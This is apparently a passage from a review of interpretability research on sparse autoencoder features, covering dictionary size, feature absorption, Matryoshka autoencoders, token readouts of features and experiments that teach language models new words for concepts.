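Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled features that ordinary dictionaries of similar size learned directly from activations.

Leask and colleagues conclude that features in large dictionaries are often not atomic. There is good evidence that the features' directions have meaningful parts, but it doesn't show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the remaining 45% could be specific to Einstein, just as the direction for "black hole" may contain something that "black" and "hole" don't. The meta-SAE also has its own penalty and dictionary size, so the parts it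 finds are no more certain to be atomic than the features it divides.

The case against a single correct dictionary size is stronger. Small dictionaries miss information. Larger ones add it, but they also split and combine features that smaller ones had already found. When the researchers used single features to classify texts, for example by language or sentiment, the best dictionary size varied by dataset, so they recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, but the penalty that causes these problems still applies at larger sizes.

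### Learning several levels at once

Two of the same researchers helped to develop a design that avoids some of these distortions. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activation on their own. The first 6,144 have to do the same, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a standard extra term, the loss adds up the errors at every size:

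L = Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. The number of active features is limited separately.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with S" but not "short". If "starts with S" is inactive, the smallest dictionary cannot rebuild any of (1, 1), and its squared error is 2. If the feature is active, the error falls to 1. The full dictionary can rebuild the activation exactly either way, so the smallest dictionary's extra error of 1 now outweighs the 0.1 saved by leaving the feature inactive. Broad features therefore keep their full range, and specific ones can add detail.

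Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK, a standard type of sparse autoencoder, on Gemma-2-2B. Like Chanin and colleagues, they measured absorption by looking for tokens where a simple classifier could identify the first letter from the activation but the features for that letter did not detect it. The results below are for an average of 40 active features.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
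|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed to represent a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one for female words such as "she" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, a new "Lily" feature had absorbed that name, so the general feature no longer covered it. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 kept both the general feature and a separate one for "Lily". Matryoshka dictionaries give slightly worse reconstructions than ordinary ones and take about 50% longer to train.

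Absorption comes mostly from the training objective and is largely avoidable, which removes a good reason to distrust learned features. But people still choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and they must decide that "starts with S" is one concept before they can measure whether a dictionary has absorbed it.

Another reply to Leask and colleagues concerns uniqueness. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistency between training runs, reports a score of 0.80 for one common type of autoencoder, on a scale where 1 means that the runs found matching features. Leask and colleagues had also found that 94% of features had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. Consistency at one size lets laboratories compare results, but it doesn't help them choose between sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points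 out that even with the nested design, useful features can change between runs or with the number of active features.

Zhang and Wang propose judging the dictionary as a whole. Ideally, its features and concepts would match one to one. A dictionary with too few features has to omit or mix concepts, while one with too many contains duplicates or features that never become active. But judging a dictionary this way requires a list of concepts at a stated level of detail, and nobody has such a list for a language model. The researcher still has to choose the level of detail, though the proposal makes that choice explicit.

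Their tests of hundreds of dictionaries also suggest that average scores can be too favourable. The ten most frequently active features typically accounted for about 8% of the total strength of all active features on a given input, and for more than 30% in some dictionaries. The features that contributed most tended to be harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. A few obscure features can therefore make up part of the description of a typical activation, even when the dictionary contains thousands of clear ones.

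### Which features have a token for a name?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes what happens when token readouts label learned features. Gurnee and colleagues took each feature's direction, used the J-lens to score every token against it, and measured how far a few tokens stood out. Their measure was excess kurtosis:

κ = average of (s − s̄)⁴ / (variance of s)² − 3

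where s is a token's score and s̄ is the average score. A bell curve gives 0. If one token out of 100 scored 10 and all the others scored 0, κ would be about 95.

A feature for numerical limits had a κ of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features. Its top tokens were forms of "limit" in more than one language, and it was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write "limit". The researchers excluded features whose readouts were sharp simply because they drove the next token. The remaining sharply readable features made up at most about 15% of the dictionary in any layer.

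The features with the lowest κ were mostly syntactic or bookkeeping features, such as those for the variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. Their top tokens were unrelated to what they seemed to represent. Gurnee and colleagues describe such features as necessary for processing text but not matching any concept that can be named.

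Requiring a feature to match a token before calling it "nameable" is too strict. "The first digit of a page range" has no token of its own, but it is a clear description of something a copy editor might think about. Some features with diffuse readouts may likewise need a phrase to describe them. Researchers could check this by repeating the measurement with a lens that includes phrases. If many more features then matched a few entries sharply, many of the diffuse readouts would have been due to the token list.

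A lack of one-word names probably doesn't fully explain what the J-lens misses, because the model can represent something that has such a name without making the word prominent. Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier to detect past tense in activations, using only information outside the strongest J-lens directions. Real past-tense sentences raised the classifier's score by about six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens token ranking. When they showed Claude some JavaScript and asked it to imagine that the code was Python, the token "python" rose in the ranking, but the corresponding classifier's score hardly changed. Claude evidently has one way of representing Python for talking about it and another for processing actual code.

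Whether such features are concepts in the ordinary sense depends partly on how the model uses them. People can usually report a concept, reason with it and apply it to new questions. A feature that only helps a model format citations supports none of these uses, even if a person can describe it exactly. The same may be true of a past-tense feature that keeps verbs consistent but has no effect on the model's answers to questions about time. An experimenter would have to switch a feature off in several kinds of task to find out what the model uses it for.

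The 15% figure also depends on the dictionary. If a larger dictionary split a loop-variable feature into ten versions but kept a single feature for "limit", the readable share would fall even though the model had not changed. Gurnee and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders may not divide the model's representations in the right places, and that one feature can mix readable and unreadable content.

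### New words for machine concepts

Some features might represent real concepts that people have no word for. *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should invent words for such concepts, on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised experts, perhaps because it recognised a pattern for which players had no concept. Researchers later extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from another program, AlphaZero, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

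A familiar label can hide differences between a model's concepts and ours. OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name as a reminder that the model's version of sentiment probably differs from ours. They also argue that words stay in use when they are general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative, which is a reasonable standard for a unit of analysis. Words can also be combined, so people can ask for more of a quality, less of it, or two qualities at once.

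They tested the idea by adding a word to a model's vocabulary and training only its vector, with the rest of the model frozen. One new word stood for responses that Google's Gemma would rate highly. When prompts asked for "extremely" good responses in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when prompts asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest, but the training examples never included the negative form.

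In a later, larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma-3-4B words for seven kinds of response, such as short, flattering or wrong answers. They then asked the model what each word meant. To check each explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured how far the model's behaviour moved from normal (0%) towards matching the training examples (100%).

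| Kind of response | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

An obvious objection is that people can understand a new word only if someone explains it in old ones. The position paper accepts that a long description may always be possible but argues that language would be unworkable without short words such as "house". In the experiments, descriptions in ordinary English worked nearly as well as the new words on average, so these concepts didn't strictly need new words. But single existing words did much worse, so a new word does save a lot of explanation.

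But a description that works on a model may mean little to a person. When asked for synonyms of a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened answers from Google's Gemini. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so a word's effect on a model doesn't show that people understand it.

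But people don't learn every word from a definition. A child can learn "dog" from examples, and a researcher could learn a machine's concept by seeing many cases and predicting new ones. If the predictions were accurate, the researcher would understand the concept in a useful sense, even without a good paraphrase. This answers the objection better than the need for brevity does.

Most of the concepts in these experiments came from people, so they are a weak test of whether machines have concepts that we lack. One exception was a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to its usual answer. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. But researchers still chose which responses the word covered. They could probably train another word for "short answers about birds", and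 its success wouldn't show that the model already treated those answers as one kind.

### Several sizes at once

Leask and colleagues' results count against learned features as natural units only if those units must have one correct size. The human evidence gives a reason to doubt this, since people seem to store a familiar word such as "walked" whole while also using its parts. A model could similarly have a representation specific to Einstein and still use "scientist" and "German" separately. A small dictionary and a large one would then each describe part of what the model does.

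The analogy with psycholinguistics doesn't show that every learned feature is a unit the model uses. Psycholinguists infer that people use both whole words and word parts from effects on the same readers. Two dictionaries, however, are two descriptions of the same activations, and both can be accurate even if the model uses only one set of units. The feature "words starting with S except 'short'" is almost certainly a product of the sparsity penalty. "Blue square" might be one too, or the model might have learned something specific to blue squares.

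Researchers could distinguish these cases by swapping parts of the Einstein direction. They could replace the "German" part with "French" and ask the model about both nationality and relativity. If the model used that part separately, its answer about nationality should change and its answer about relativity should not. They could then keep all the shared parts and replace only the remainder with that of another German physicist, such as Max Planck. If the model now answered questions about relativity with facts about quantum theory but still gave the nationality as German, it would be using both the shared parts and something specific to the person.
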